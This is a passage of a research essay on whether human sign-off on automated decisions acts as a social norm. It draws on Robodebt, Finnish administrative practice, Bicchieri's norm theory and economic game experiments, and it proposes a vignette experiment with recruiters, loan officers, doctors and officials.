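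Finnish authorities limit automation according to the kind of judgement a case needs. According to *Automated decision-making*, Finland's Legal Register Centre, which keeps registers for the justice system, automates only tasks that need no case-by-case consideration or where a person has already done that part. Where a case needs a person's judgement, it comes before the automated decision, so nobody has to sign off afterwards. A legislature can therefore protect human judgement without requiring sign-off.

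### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known case of a government that removed human checks and harmed people on a large scale. The welfare department compared the income people reported while on benefits with their tax records. Before the scheme, officers investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year and could ask employers for pay records. From 2016, an online system sent up to 20,000 letters a week and left people to explain the difference, sometimes with pay slips several years old. If they did not, the system could calculate a debt by averaging their income.

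Averaging produced false debts because benefits depended on income in each two-week period. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half, correctly reporting no income. The software would divide A$26,000 by the 26 fortnights in the year, assign A$1,000 of income to each, and issue a demand that she repay benefits she had been entitled to.

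In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A royal commission heard from families who linked the scheme to suicides. Its July 2023 report called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

Sign-off alone would not have made the debts lawful. During the first phase, from 2015, staff raised debts by hand using the same averaging. An officer who approved the student's debt because the arithmetic was correct would have confirmed a false claim. The old procedure protected people because officers looked for better evidence and could handle too few cases for any error to affect many people.

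The case also provides some evidence about norms. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned superiors in 2017 that the scheme was treating people unjustly, and other staff objected too. Some officers therefore believed that they owed people a proper check. But their superiors wanted the savings, and the scheme continued for more than two years. If senior officials shared a norm of human review, it was too weak to stop them. Officers who agreed with Taylor may have kept quiet because they expected disapproval from above, in which case normative expectations helped keep the automated scheme running.

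In November 2019 the department stopped relying on averaging alone and began requiring further proof. The government refunded the money, settled a class action and in September 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The royal commission recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, that departments explain their systems in plain language, that outside experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms, and that a body monitor and audit the systems. The government agreed to consider a consistent legal framework for automation and began a consultation in late 2024. It thus drew lessons mainly about appeals, openness and auditing, and did not require an official to approve every decision.

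A scandal may still change how officials treat automated advice. *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, run soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The civil servants did not follow advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, as citizens had in an earlier study. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more aware of discrimination. The experiment does not show whether they had changed their own views or expected more scrutiny from others.

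### What Finnish officials consider legitimate

*Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports randomised experiments with 842 top-level public administrators in Finland and a representative sample of 3,245 citizens. Participants judged automated decision-making in child protection services. The researchers varied whether the algorithm was transparent and whether a person had discretion over the decision. Both features made the process seem more legitimate to both groups, and the effects were larger among the administrators.

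This reversed a prediction in *AI in the Public Eye*, a conference abstract written before the citizen survey, that the public would value disclosure more than officials did. According to the abstract, the earlier survey covered 932 civil servants, and disclosure and human involvement both considerably improved their view of the process.

Senior administrators may value human discretion because they know how much a child protection file leaves out. They also have a stake in keeping it, since discretion is a large part of their work and authority. A similar preference among citizens is harder to explain by self-interest. It also contrasts with the UK experiment on visas and parking permits, where an official's share of the decision hardly mattered. Removing a child from a family is far graver than refusing a parking permit, so people may want human judgement in one and not care about it in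 the other.

The opinions of administrators like these matter to a junior official. If she believes that her superiors consider human discretion essential, she may well be right. However, the experiment measured only the superiors' own views, not what junior officials believe about them. Calling a process legitimate is also a weaker claim than saying that an official has a duty to approve each decision.

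### Whom doctors and officials answer to

A doctor keeps her licence when she changes employers, so her reference network probably extends beyond her hospital to her specialty and the medical board. Yang and colleagues point out that doctors also depend on one another for referrals, because patients often can't judge a doctor's quality. A hospital executive could tell doctors to stop reviewing an AI's prescriptions, but would find it harder to change what the profession thinks of doctors who do.

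An official's power comes with her post, and she answers mainly to superiors, who can reassign her or take away her delegated authority. Courts can overturn her decisions and voters can remove the minister, but both act late and seldom deal with her personally. Justice Murphy's ruling on the averaged debts came six years after the first phase began and five years after full automation began. An official who signed carefully during that time could expect little reward from courts or voters.

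If this is right, a norm of human sign-off should be more fragile in government than in medicine. A minister who wanted faster decisions could change a whole department's expectations at once, while a medical norm would have many independent defenders. The Utah board's protest and the continuation of Robodebt despite staff objections fit this prediction, but two cases from different countries are a weak test.

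### Which explanation fits government?

| Explanation | Evidence | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Weak | Officials may fear blame, but Robodebt's managers expected savings from removing checks |
| Legal duty | Strong where a case needs discretion, weak elsewhere | Some statutes require an official's judgement, while others let computers decide |
| Custom | Weak | Officials signed decisions long before computers, but their signatures also had legal effect |
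| Moral rule | Weak to moderate | Finnish administrators consider human discretion more legitimate, and some Robodebt staff objected at a risk to themselves |
| Descriptive norm | Weak | The experiments did not ask officials what their colleagues do |
| Social norm | Weak | Senior officials value human discretion, but no study shows that their staff expect this and sign because of it |

The grade for legal duty applies to whether a person signs off, not to how well that person reviews. A statute can require an official to make the decision, but a court sees only the cases that people challenge.

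## What happens when others stop signing off, or sign without reviewing?

Suppose every loan officer at a bank says a person should review each refusal, but one officer notices that her colleagues approve theirs within seconds. She still believes they think she should review refusals (her normative expectation), but she no longer believes they review their own (her empirical expectation). If a social norm was her only reason for reviewing, we would expect her to stop, because following such a norm depends on holding both beliefs. Experiments on sharing money give some support to this prediction, but their results differ on how much other people's conduct matters.

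### When conduct and opinion conflict

In *Do the Right Thing*, Bicchieri and Xiao (2008) tested the prediction with a $10 dictator game. The players who divided the money chose among seven splits, none of which let them keep everything. Before choosing, they read one or two messages about people who had played the game a year earlier.

| | What 60% of earlier dividers did | What 60% of earlier dividers said one should do |
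|---|---|---|
| Fair message | Shared about equally ($5-$5 or $6-$4) | Share about equally |
| Selfish message | Kept about as much as they could ($9-$1 or $8-$2) | Keep about as much as possible |

Results had varied across earlier sessions, so the researchers could send different messages that were all true by choosing which sessions to describe. Dividers also guessed what others in the current experiment would do and think, and earned money for correct guesses. The messages changed their expectations and their choices. According to Bicchieri and colleagues, a divider who expected 50% of the others to share fairly was about 6% more likely to do so than one who expected 45%.

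Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, describe an experiment in which some people dividing money read conflicting messages, for example that most others had been selfish but most said one should share. Only the message about what others had done affected these people's choices. Bicchieri and Sontuoso suggest that people who see others breaking a norm no longer feel they have to follow it. If so, an officer who signs off on automated decisions would skip her reviews when she sees colleagues skip theirs, even if she hears them praise careful reviews.

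Raihani and McAuliffe (2014), in *Dictator Game Giving*, consider the same results inconclusive. They point out that the share of fair splits did not differ between the two groups that received conflicting messages, which suggests that conduct and opinion had equal influence. The claim that conduct prevails rests on a further analysis of what dividers said they expected. In that analysis, dividers' beliefs about what others thought right had no significant effect once Bicchieri and Xiao controlled for what dividers expected others to do.

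That analysis is weaker evidence because the researchers randomly assigned the messages but not the expectations. A divider who had already decided to keep $9 may have told herself that everyone does. A message about opinion may also have worked by changing what dividers expected others to do.

Raihani and McAuliffe then ran their own experiment online with 1,200 American dividers, who had $1 each. Some read that most people give at least 20 or 50 cents. Others read that "it is suggested" they give at least that much, and a control group read an irrelevant fact about the age of the website's users. Dividers who read a suggestion were more likely than the control group to give the stated amount. Reading what most people give had no clear effect.

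This seems to contradict the earlier study, but the suggestion appeared to come from the experimenter, so it was more like an instruction from the officer's supervisor than an opinion from her colleagues. People may also have learned little from the message about conduct, since 38% and 48% of the two control groups gave at least half anyway. Nobody in this experiment read conflicting messages, whereas some people in the nine-country experiment on social distancing did, and there conduct had no general advantage over opinion. An officer who sees her colleagues skip reviews will probably be more inclined to skip hers, but a clear demand from her supervisor could outweigh their example.

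### How violations spread

Drawing attention to violations can encourage more of them. Raihani and McAuliffe describe a study in an American forest where visitors were stealing petrified wood. Signs prohibited this, but visitors stole more when other signs stated that many past visitors had taken wood. A compliance department could make the same mistake by sending a memo complaining that most officers skip their reviews.

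People are less likely to copy a violation if they see that somebody disapproves of it. In a littering experiment, participants watched a stranger drop litter in an already dirty place. They were less likely to drop their own if someone had swept the existing litter into a pile. A bank could send a similar signal by having a second officer visibly reopen files that a colleague had approved too quickly.

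Information about the average can also weaken good behaviour. In a study of 287 American households, researchers told people how their energy use compared with their neighbours'. Heavy users cut back, but light users began to use more. This increase disappeared when the researchers added a smiling or sad face to show approval or disapproval. *Experiments on norm focusing and losses in dictator games* makes a similar argument about sharing money: if people learn that the average gift is less than half, they should feel less bound to split equally. A bank that published the average time its officers spend on a file might slow down the hasty ones but speed up the careful ones.

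Sanctions can prevent this kind of decline. Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe an experiment by Reuben and Riedl in which groups contributed to a shared fund. Without punishment, contributions in every group moved towards zero. When members could punish one another, many groups kept contributing. Loan officers could punish a colleague for a missing signature, but they will rarely know when a colleague has signed without reading the file. How quickly a norm declines may also depend on how close people are to one another, which *Social Proximity and the Erosion of Norm Compliance* (Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues, 2022) examines.

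### Bicchieri's utility function

Bicchieri's 2006 book gives a formula for how much someone values an outcome when a norm applies. In words, it equals her own payoff minus a penalty if anyone breaks the norm. The penalty is the largest loss that the violation causes anyone else, multiplied by how much she cares about the norm. Bicchieri and Sontuoso write it as

*Uᵢ(s) = πᵢ(s) − kᵢ · max max { πₘ(Nⱼ(s₋ⱼ), s₋ⱼ) − πₘ(s), 0 }*

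Here *s* is what everyone does, *πᵢ(s)* is person *i*'s own payoff and *kᵢ* is how much she cares about the norm. Person *j* is whoever breaks it, possibly *i* herself. *Nⱼ(s₋ⱼ)* is what the norm requires *j* to do, given what everyone else does. The expression in braces is how much another person *m* loses because *j* did not comply, or zero if *m* loses nothing. One maximum runs over the situations the norm covers and the other over everyone except *j*.

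Suppose that when one of the two loan officers who share a branch does a careful review, it takes time the reviewer values at 3 but improves the branch's reputation, a benefit worth 2 to each officer. Under the norm, each officer should review if the other does.

If both review, each gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If one officer skips while her colleague reviews, she gets 2, but the colleague gets 2 − 3 = −1, which is 2 less than if both had reviewed. The officer's utility is therefore 2 − 2*k*, so she does better by reviewing if *k* is more than one half.

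If she expects her colleague to skip, she does better by skipping too, however much she cares about the norm. Skipping gives her 0, because the norm does not require her to review alone. Reviewing gives her −1, minus another 2*k* because her colleague's skipping now breaks the norm and leaves her worse off. A manager therefore could not get her to review by making her care more about reviewing, unless she also came to expect her colleague to review.

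Neither expectation appears as a number in this formula, which describes people who already hold both. Bicchieri and Sontuoso's later version adds a term for what a person expects others to do. In shortened form it is

*uᵢ = mᵢ − kᵢdᵢ(1 + total loss to others)*

where *mᵢ* is the person's own payoff. The term *dᵢ* is 1 if she believes that everyone else will follow some rule of behaviour, and 0 otherwise. When it is 0, the whole penalty disappears and only her own payoff matters. This version adds up everyone's losses instead of taking the largest, and measures them against what people initially expected to get.

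### An illustration with numbers

The following calculation is a simplified illustration, not Bicchieri's own formula. Suppose an officer expects a share *E* of her colleagues to review decisions and a share *N* to approve of reviewing. She reviews if 10 × *E* × *N* is greater than 4, where 4 represents the time and effort a review takes.

The table compares this rule with one that adds the two expectations, 5*E* + 5*N*. Both rules have a maximum of 10.

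| *E* | *N* | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 8.1: reviews | 9: reviews |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7: stops | 6: reviews |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.7: stops | 6: reviews |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9: stops | 3: stops |

If the expectations multiply, the officer stops reviewing when she learns that only 30% of her colleagues review, even though she still thinks 90% approve of reviewing. If they add, she continues, and would do so even if nobody else reviewed, because approval alone would contribute 4.5. Multiplication is closer to Bicchieri's definition, since an officer who puts either expectation at zero has no reason to review. The nine-country results fell between the two patterns.

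The multiplied version also shows how officers can stop reviewing one after another without any of them changing her mind about what colleagues approve of. Suppose all ten officers review and put *N* at 0.9, so each continues while 9*E* exceeds her own cost. Three officers have long queues, and their costs are 8.5, 7.5 and 6.5. One of the other seven stops reviewing for personal reasons, which lowers *E* from 1 to 0.9 and 9*E* to 8.1. The officer with a cost of 8.5 then stops, which lowers 9*E* to 7.2. The officer with a cost of 7.5 stops next, which lowers it to 6.3, and the officer with a cost of 6.5 then stops too.

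*Experiments on norm focusing* cites evidence that people tend to infer what others approve of from what is common, so in practice *N* would probably fall too.

She may also stop for reasons unrelated to her colleagues. If a heavier workload doubled the burden of a review from 4 to 8, her motivation to review, at 8.1, would still just exceed it. At a burden of 9 she would stop, even if both expectations were as high as before. A bank that saw reviews decline after staff cuts could not tell from the decline alone whether a norm had weakened.

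### Signing without reviewing

An officer can stop reviewing decisions but keep signing them. In *Norm Manipulation, Norm Evasion*, Bicchieri and Chavez (2013) used an ultimatum game, in which the recipient can reject an offer, to study how people behave when others cannot tell whether they have followed a norm.

Each of 32 proposers had $10 to divide. They could split it equally, keep $8 and offer $2, or let a coin choose between these two divisions. If the recipient accepted either result, the coin gave the proposer $6.50 on average, more than the $5 from an equal split, and it could still pass as fair. Everyone played three versions of the game, which differed in what the recipient knew.

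| What the recipient knew | Equal split | $8 for the proposer | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin was available, and whether the proposer used it | 14 | 4 | 14 |
| Nothing about the coin | 18 | 11 | 3 |
| The coin was available, but not whether the proposer used it | 14 | 15 | 3 |

When everything was open, 44% of proposers chose the coin. Bicchieri and Chavez call this norm manipulation, choosing the interpretation of a norm that suits oneself best. These proposers seem to have been sincere, since 11 of the 14 considered the coin fair. But 81% of all proposers considered it fair, compared with 52% of recipients. Proposers also overestimated how many recipients considered it fair, guessing 76% on average.

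Norm evasion is the deliberate, private violation of a norm. When recipients could not tell whether an $8-$2 offer came from a coin flip, 15 proposers chose that division themselves. Eleven of them considered it unfair, and on average the 15 thought only 21% of recipients would call it fair. Of the 14 proposers who had openly used the coin, ten chose the $8 themselves when it could pass as the coin's result.

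Secrecy also made rejection seem less likely. When the origin of a deliberate $8-$2 offer was hidden, 71% of proposers expected most recipients to accept it, compared with 48% when everything was open. Some proposers may therefore have shared equally in the open version only because they feared losing the money. Everyone played the versions in the same order, so fatigue or practice may also explain part of the change. But Bicchieri and Chavez had already found in *Behaving as Expected* (2010) that hiding information about the available offers affected how fairly proposers behaved.

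At the bank, an officer evades the norm if she believes she owes each applicant a review but signs off on refusals without reading them. She manipulates it if she glances at the risk score, sincerely counts that as a review and assumes her colleagues would too. She may also tell herself that her real duty is to process applications quickly. In a trust game that Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe, when two principles conflicted, participants likewise tended to support the one that favoured them.

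The two problems need different remedies. If officers evade the norm, the bank can record whether they opened each file, although an officer could open a file without reading it. If they manipulate the norm, such a record will not help much, because they already believe they are complying. The bank would have to specify what a review involves, such as comparing the applicant's stated income with the payslips.

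### Do reviewers correct the machine's mistakes?

Even an officer who reads every file may not catch the model's mistakes. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review of the research, concludes that people struggle to tell accurate outputs from inaccurate ones and sometimes introduce errors into correct outputs. People working with an AI rarely do better than the AI alone.

The review gives the example of an AI that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, while doctors diagnose 80% correctly. Suppose there are 100 patients, each diagnosis is a yes or a no, and a doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the doctor overrides the AI whenever she disagrees, she will correct 8 of its 10 errors but replace 18 of its 90 correct diagnoses with wrong ones, leaving 80 correct instead of 90. She improves the result only if she can tell which disagreements she is likely to be right about.

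People do not always learn to disregard poor recommendations with practice. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU AI Act was still a proposal, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to do so even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The recruiters and bankers in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment also did not reliably correct a discriminatory AI.

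People may also stop paying attention because a machine usually works. In 2018 a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in the United States, after driving itself for almost 20 minutes. It alerted its operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision. The operator was monitoring a car rather than signing off on decisions, but an officer who has approved hundreds of correct refusals may become complacent in much the same way and stop reviewing, even if all her colleagues still review.

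Giving people fewer options can improve their decisions but make them feel less responsible. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. An AI left participants with six, four, two or one of the possible actions, and each time they had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. The correct action was among those available in the first nine situations.

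Participants with one option were the most accurate, because they only had to accept the AI's choice. They were also quicker than the others and felt less responsible for a crash. Those with two or four options were no more accurate than those with six, and felt about as responsible.

Participants with one option rejected it in 22 of 700 decisions, about 3%. The option was correct in nine situations out of ten, so this figure doesn't measure how often people missed errors. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, and rejecting them all would not have saved the drone. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices", which make people appear to be in control without giving them a way to prevent harm. A loan officer is in a similar position if her screen has a "reject" button but she has neither the time nor the authority to use it.

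Human reviewers do sometimes succeed. The Parliament Magazine mentions child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice, and operators who took control when their self-driving cars got into danger. The physicians in Utah's Doctronic pilot disagreed with some of the AI's recommended renewals. Reviewers may do better when they have their own evidence, such as what a family has told a child welfare worker, than when they can only look at the machine's output.

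A bank cannot use these examples to predict how many errors its own officers will catch. The article recommends randomised trials for each high-risk use of AI, to find out whether people can use good advice and reject bad advice. For loan refusals, a bank could compare the final decisions on files that officers reviewed with those on similar files that the model decided alone. If review did not improve the decisions, strengthening a norm of review would take up officers' time without helping applicants.

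### Do colleagues expect a review or a signature?

The officer's colleagues may expect her to read each file, or only to make sure no refusal goes out without an approval. Recruiters judged on speed have some reason to think a signature is enough, while Utah's Medical Licensing Board presumably expects doctors to look for side effects and drug interactions. But neither case shows what signers generally expect of one another.

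If colleagues expect each other only to sign, the norm can still keep the log complete and give applicants a named person to complain to. It may also maintain public trust. In-Mind reports strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved, and notes that even a symbolic role can make the process feel more familiar. But applicants may then wrongly believe that somebody has checked their refusal. The norm could last a long time because anyone who opens the log can see a missing signature.

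If colleagues expect a real review, officers have a reason to look for errors, provided they have the time and authority to correct them. But a norm of reviewing is harder to maintain than a norm of signing, because reading is less visible. An officer may be careful only because she takes her colleagues' signatures as proof that they review too. If the bank published how long each file had stayed open, and the times were too short for a real review, she might stop reviewing.

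The bank can make honest reviewing more visible without publishing everyone's lapses. It could ask officers to write a short reason for each approval, or to discuss at a weekly meeting the refusals they had changed. Colleagues would then see examples of reviews, which could raise their empirical expectations. Some officers might paste the same reason into every file, but a colleague who read a few files could notice this.

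If reviews take longer and the bank makes no such changes, officers will probably stop reading the files before they stop signing. Skipping the reading saves most of the time and doesn't show in the log, while skipping the signature saves only a click and is much easier for others to notice.

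## What would a vignette experiment on human sign-off look like?

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether human sign-off is a social norm. The design proposed here adapts the two-by-two vignette that Bicchieri and colleagues used in nine countries during the pandemic. In the new version, the main character is a recruiter whose software rejects job applicants.

### The story

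Each respondent reads one version, with either "most" or "few" in each of two places.

> Sam has just joined a team of recruiters at a large company. The team's software compares each application with the requirements of the job and decides which applicants to reject. Recruiters can let the software send its rejections automatically, or they can hold the rejections, read each application, and then approve or change the decision. An outside auditor recently found that about 5 of every 100 applicants the software rejected deserved an interview. A recruiter who reads the applications finds about 3 of those 5 and makes no new mistakes. Reading them takes half an hour a day. Everyone on the team knows these figures. The law allows both ways of working, the company has no rule about it, and the choice does not affect anyone's pay or promotion. Sam has learned that **most / few** of the other recruiters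 on the team hold the rejections and read the applications. In an anonymous survey, **most / few** of them said that a recruiter should do this because it is the right thing to do.

Respondents then rate from 1 to 10 how likely Sam is to hold the rejections and read the applications. Afterwards they explain their rating in a sentence and say whether Sam should do so, much as Bicchieri and colleagues ask about Mr. Badji.

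Sam is new to the team because norms influence people most when they are unsure what to do. *Would I regret being different?* used a new employee for the same reason. Making Sam new makes an effect easier to detect, but it may exaggerate how much an experienced recruiter would respond. A later version could give Sam ten years on the team.

In this story, signing off includes reading the application. Colleagues may expect only a signature, so another version should describe recruiters who approve each rejection without opening the file. If respondents react to colleagues' expectations only in that version, the norm applies to signing but not to reviewing.

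### Changes for lending, medicine and government

The other fields need a different character, decision and legal position. The figures for accuracy, time and errors caught can stay the same.

| Field | Main character | What the software does | Legal position in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | A loan officer at a bank | Refuses small personal loans | The bank may refuse loans automatically if applicants can appeal |
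| Medicine | A doctor at a clinic | Renews routine prescriptions | The state lets the software renew these drugs alone, and doctors are not liable for its renewals |
| Government | A benefits official | Decides that a claimant must repay money | A statute treats the software's decision as the department's own |

In medicine the errors are renewals that a doctor should have refused, so the auditor's figure becomes 5 wrong renewals in every 100.

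Even with identical figures, a mistake can do more harm in medicine than in hiring. A wrongly renewed drug can injure someone, while a wrongly rejected applicant misses an interview. A higher average rating in medicine would therefore not show that doctors have a stronger norm. Researchers should compare the four versions within each field, where the stakes are the same.

Some doctors may not believe the legal position in the vignette, because it contradicts what they know about prescribing. Setting the vignette in Utah would make that position more plausible, but what respondents had heard about the state's pilots might then influence their answers.

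### Information or a norm?

If respondents think Sam is less likely to read the applications when few colleagues do, they may believe Sam is following a norm. But they may also infer that the software is reliable, because experienced recruiters would read the applications if it made many mistakes. In that case, they would expect Sam to skip the reading because it seems unnecessary, even if Sam had no wish to conform.

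A small calculation shows how strong this inference could be. Suppose a respondent starts out thinking the software is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. She believes there is an 80% chance that few colleagues would read the applications if it is reliable, and a 30% chance if it is not. After learning that few do, she should put the probability that it is reliable at

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 73%

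After learning that most do, she should put it at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 22%. The software would then seem much more reliable in one version than in the other, although only the colleagues' conduct changed. Unlike in the pandemic study, this inference works in the same direction as a norm and could easily be mistaken for one.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, describe the general problem. Let *Z* be the version a respondent reads and *B(Z)* her resulting belief about some background fact, such as the software's accuracy. The experiment isolates the effect of colleagues' conduct only if

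*B*(most) = *B*(few)

for every background fact that could affect her answer. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this, because respondents form these beliefs after they read the story.

Dafoe and colleagues tested several remedies with 3,080 Americans, who read about a country developing nuclear weapons. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it was not. Those who read about a democracy also thought the country was richer, more likely to be mostly Christian and more likely to be a US ally. Telling respondents to treat the situation as general barely helped. Stating the country's alliances and trade reduced the differences in beliefs about those facts but rarely removed them, and large differences remained in beliefs about its wealth and religion.

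The auditor's figures in Sam's story are a remedy of this kind. Respondents who see them should infer less about accuracy, but may still infer that the applicants are weak, the team is overworked or the manager secretly dislikes delays. Adding a sentence to rule out each of these would make the story tedious and eventually implausible.

Dafoe and colleagues had more success when they built an accident into the story. In their version, an assassin shot the president of a fragile democracy, and whether the president survived determined whether the country stayed democratic. Respondents had less reason to connect the outcome with the country's wealth or religion. Sam's story could use a lottery:

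> The company has 20 recruiting teams, which use the same software on similar applications. In half of the teams, most recruiters read the rejected applications, and in the other half few do. In half of the teams, most recruiters think they should read them, and in the other half few think so. All four combinations are equally common. The differences come from the managers who first trained each team. A lottery decided which team Sam joined.

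Everyone who reads this version learns that half the teams read the applications and half do not, so they all have the same evidence about the software. The only difference is whether Sam's own colleagues read them. If the ratings still depend on what those colleagues do, the software's reliability is a much less likely explanation.

The lottery has drawbacks too. In another experiment by Dafoe and colleagues, a company gave out childcare places by lottery. Respondents' other beliefs about the company still differed somewhat between winners and losers, perhaps because they imagined different numbers of places. Sam's version therefore states how common each kind of team is. Respondents may also treat all 20 teams as Sam's reference network, which would weaken the effect of the immediate colleagues. It makes sense to run both versions and compare them.

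### Why each story needs both expectations

People also infer what others approve of from what others do. Eriksson and Strimling (2015) point out that what others do is evidence of what is sensible, and that avoiding disapproval is usually sensible. A common practice can therefore influence people partly because they infer that others approve of it.

Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) measured this inference in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*. Participants rated how far other people would approve of various acts, such as cheating on a test, then did so again after learning that either 20% or 80% of the people in a story did them. Across five studies, learning that an act was common raised perceived approval by about 0.8 standard deviations, and learning that it was uncommon lowered it by about 0.2. Participants' own moral views hardly changed.

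This is why Sam's story states both expectations, but respondents may still doubt the mixed versions. If few recruiters read the applications but most say they should, a respondent may decide that the recruiters don't mean it. Careful wording may not prevent this doubt, because Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015), in *Bidirectional associations between descriptive and injunctive norms*, found that people strongly associate "common" with "moral" even in a test of automatic associations.

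The researchers should therefore check what respondents believed. After the rating, with the story no longer on screen, respondents could answer these questions:

- Of every 10 recruiters on Sam's team, how many read the applications?
- How many sincerely think that recruiters should?
- Of every 100 rejections, how many are mistakes?
- How many of those mistakes would Sam find?
- Could Sam get into legal or professional trouble for not reading them?

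Answers about the colleagues' conduct should differ between the "most" and "few" versions of conduct, but not between the versions of opinion. The reverse should hold for answers about the colleagues' sincere opinions. The other three answers should be about the same in every version.

*Would I regret being different?* excluded participants who misremembered the story. For Sam's story, it would be safer to keep such participants in the main analysis. The mixed versions may be harder to remember, and excluding more people from those groups could make the groups less comparable.

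### Practitioners and the public

Respondents' predictions about Sam reveal their own preferences only if they think of Sam as someone like themselves. A recruiter may easily see Sam that way. A member of the public who has never hired anyone is more likely to report what she believes about recruiters, or what she would want as an applicant. The diagnosis should therefore be based on answers from recruiters for hiring, loan officers for lending, doctors for medicine and benefits officials for government.

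A public sample is still useful. If the public expects Sam to read the applications whatever colleagues do, but recruiters expect Sam to do what colleagues do, applicants may be relying on a protection that could disappear when a team's habits change. A public sample is also cheaper, so researchers can use it to find confusing wording before approaching practitioners.

Asking about Sam should reduce the pressure to give a respectable answer, but it may also change which expectation matters. In *Descriptive norms for me, injunctive norms for you*, Zou and Savani (2019) found that, for decisions about taking risks, what peers did influenced people's own choices more, while what peers approved of influenced their recommendations to others more. Respondents who slip from predicting Sam's choice into advising Sam might therefore give too much weight to what colleagues approve of. Half of the practitioners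 could read a version about "you" instead of Sam, to see whether the pattern changes.

### Whose expectations matter?

The main story concerns colleagues of equal rank. A second experiment could test whether a recruiter's reference network includes other people. Every version would say that most colleagues read the applications. The versions would differ in whether most or few colleagues, senior managers and applicants think a recruiter should read them. Varying the three groups' opinions separately gives eight versions. Applicants appear only through their opinions because they have no rejections to review.

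If recruiters' ratings rise with managers' approval but not with applicants', the network probably includes managers but not applicants. However, respondents may read a manager's opinion as an instruction, even though the company has no rule. A recruiter who follows an implied order because she wants to protect her career is acting out of self-interest, so the question about professional trouble is especially important in this version.

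Researchers can also ask practitioners directly whose opinions they respect, and Bicchieri and Noah describe three ways to do this. In the cheapest, each person names those people and guesses whose opinions they respect in turn. In the second, the researcher also interviews the people named. The most complete method surveys everyone in the group, which would be practical in a recruiting department of 40 people but not across a whole profession. Practitioners may name people the researchers had not thought of, such as former colleagues or the hiring managers who receive the shortlists.

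### What do practitioners really expect?

The vignette shows whether recruiters would respond to certain expectations, but a norm can explain what they do now only if they actually hold those expectations. So after the vignette, they should answer matched questions about their own workplace.

| Subject | Question | Reward for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Own conduct | "Some recruiters here read applications before the software's rejections go out, and some do not. Do you usually read them?" | No |
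| Personal normative belief | "Should recruiters here do this because it is the right thing to do?" | No |
| Empirical expectation | "Of every 100 recruiters here, how many said they usually read them?" | Yes |
| Normative expectation | "Of every 100 recruiters here, how many said recruiters should do this because it is the right thing to do?" | Yes |
| Sanctions | "What would happen if colleagues found out that someone never read them?" | No |

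The question about sanctions comes from Bicchieri and Noah, who use expected punishment as an indirect measure of normative expectations. It also helps separate recruiters who fear a reaction from those who accept their colleagues' expectation as reasonable. Niszczota and Antoniou combined the two in their instructions for rating appropriateness. They defined appropriate conduct as what most people agree is correct or ethical, and added that someone might be angry about inappropriate conduct.

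For the rewarded questions, researchers could survey whole recruiting departments at perhaps 20 companies and pay each recruiter for accurate guesses about colleagues in her department. An online panel would not work well, because the guesses researchers could check would be about other panel members, strangers who are probably not in her reference network.

These guesses may be inaccurate. In the shared-fund experiment by Mutzner and colleagues, the median guess was 40.8 tokens and actual contributions were 41.0, but participants had seen the group's total after every round. Recruiters rarely get such feedback. Recruiters are also asked what their colleagues *said* they do, because researchers can check that. A recruiter who thinks her colleagues exaggerate will therefore give a higher number than she believes to be true. Companies with reliable software logs could instead ask what share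 of applications colleagues opened.

The order of the questions also matters. Bicchieri and colleagues report evidence from money games that asking people about their expectations first can change their behavior. But if the vignette comes first, a story about a careless team may affect what respondents report about their own team. The researchers could ask half of the practitioners about their expectations a week before the vignette and the other half a week after it.

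### A manager who sets the policy

Recruiters often have no choice about signing off, because their company decides whether rejections need approval. A separate vignette should therefore describe Alex, the head of recruiting at a company about to install the software. Alex decides whether a recruiter must read every application before a rejection goes out. Versions of the vignette should vary whether most or few comparable companies require this, and whether most or few heads of recruiting think a company should.

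Heads of recruiting would be the main respondents. The story would keep the audit results and the legal position, and include the yearly cost of the reviews and the fact that applicants cannot find out which companies require them. Without that last detail, "most companies require it" could suggest that Alex's company will lose good applicants if it does not require a review, which is a commercial reason rather than a norm.

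The information problem is worse here. Companies can test software more thoroughly than a single recruiter can, so their choices are better evidence of what works. It is also harder to invent an accidental reason for those choices. One possible story is that the supplier switched the review on or off at random before delivery, and most companies left the setting alone. But respondents may then think the companies never made a decision, in which case their conduct is little evidence of a norm.

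Alex's policy is also a decision about how other people should work. If Zou and Savani's finding extends beyond risk, other managers' opinions could influence Alex more than colleagues' opinions influence Sam.

### How many respondents?

The sample size needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. In the nine-country study, the standard deviation of the ratings was between 2.3 and 3.0 points in every version, so a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is about half a point on the ten-point scale.

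To detect a difference of *d* standard deviations between two versions, each version needs about

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

respondents. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning that the study would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. With *d* = 0.2, this gives about 393 people per version.

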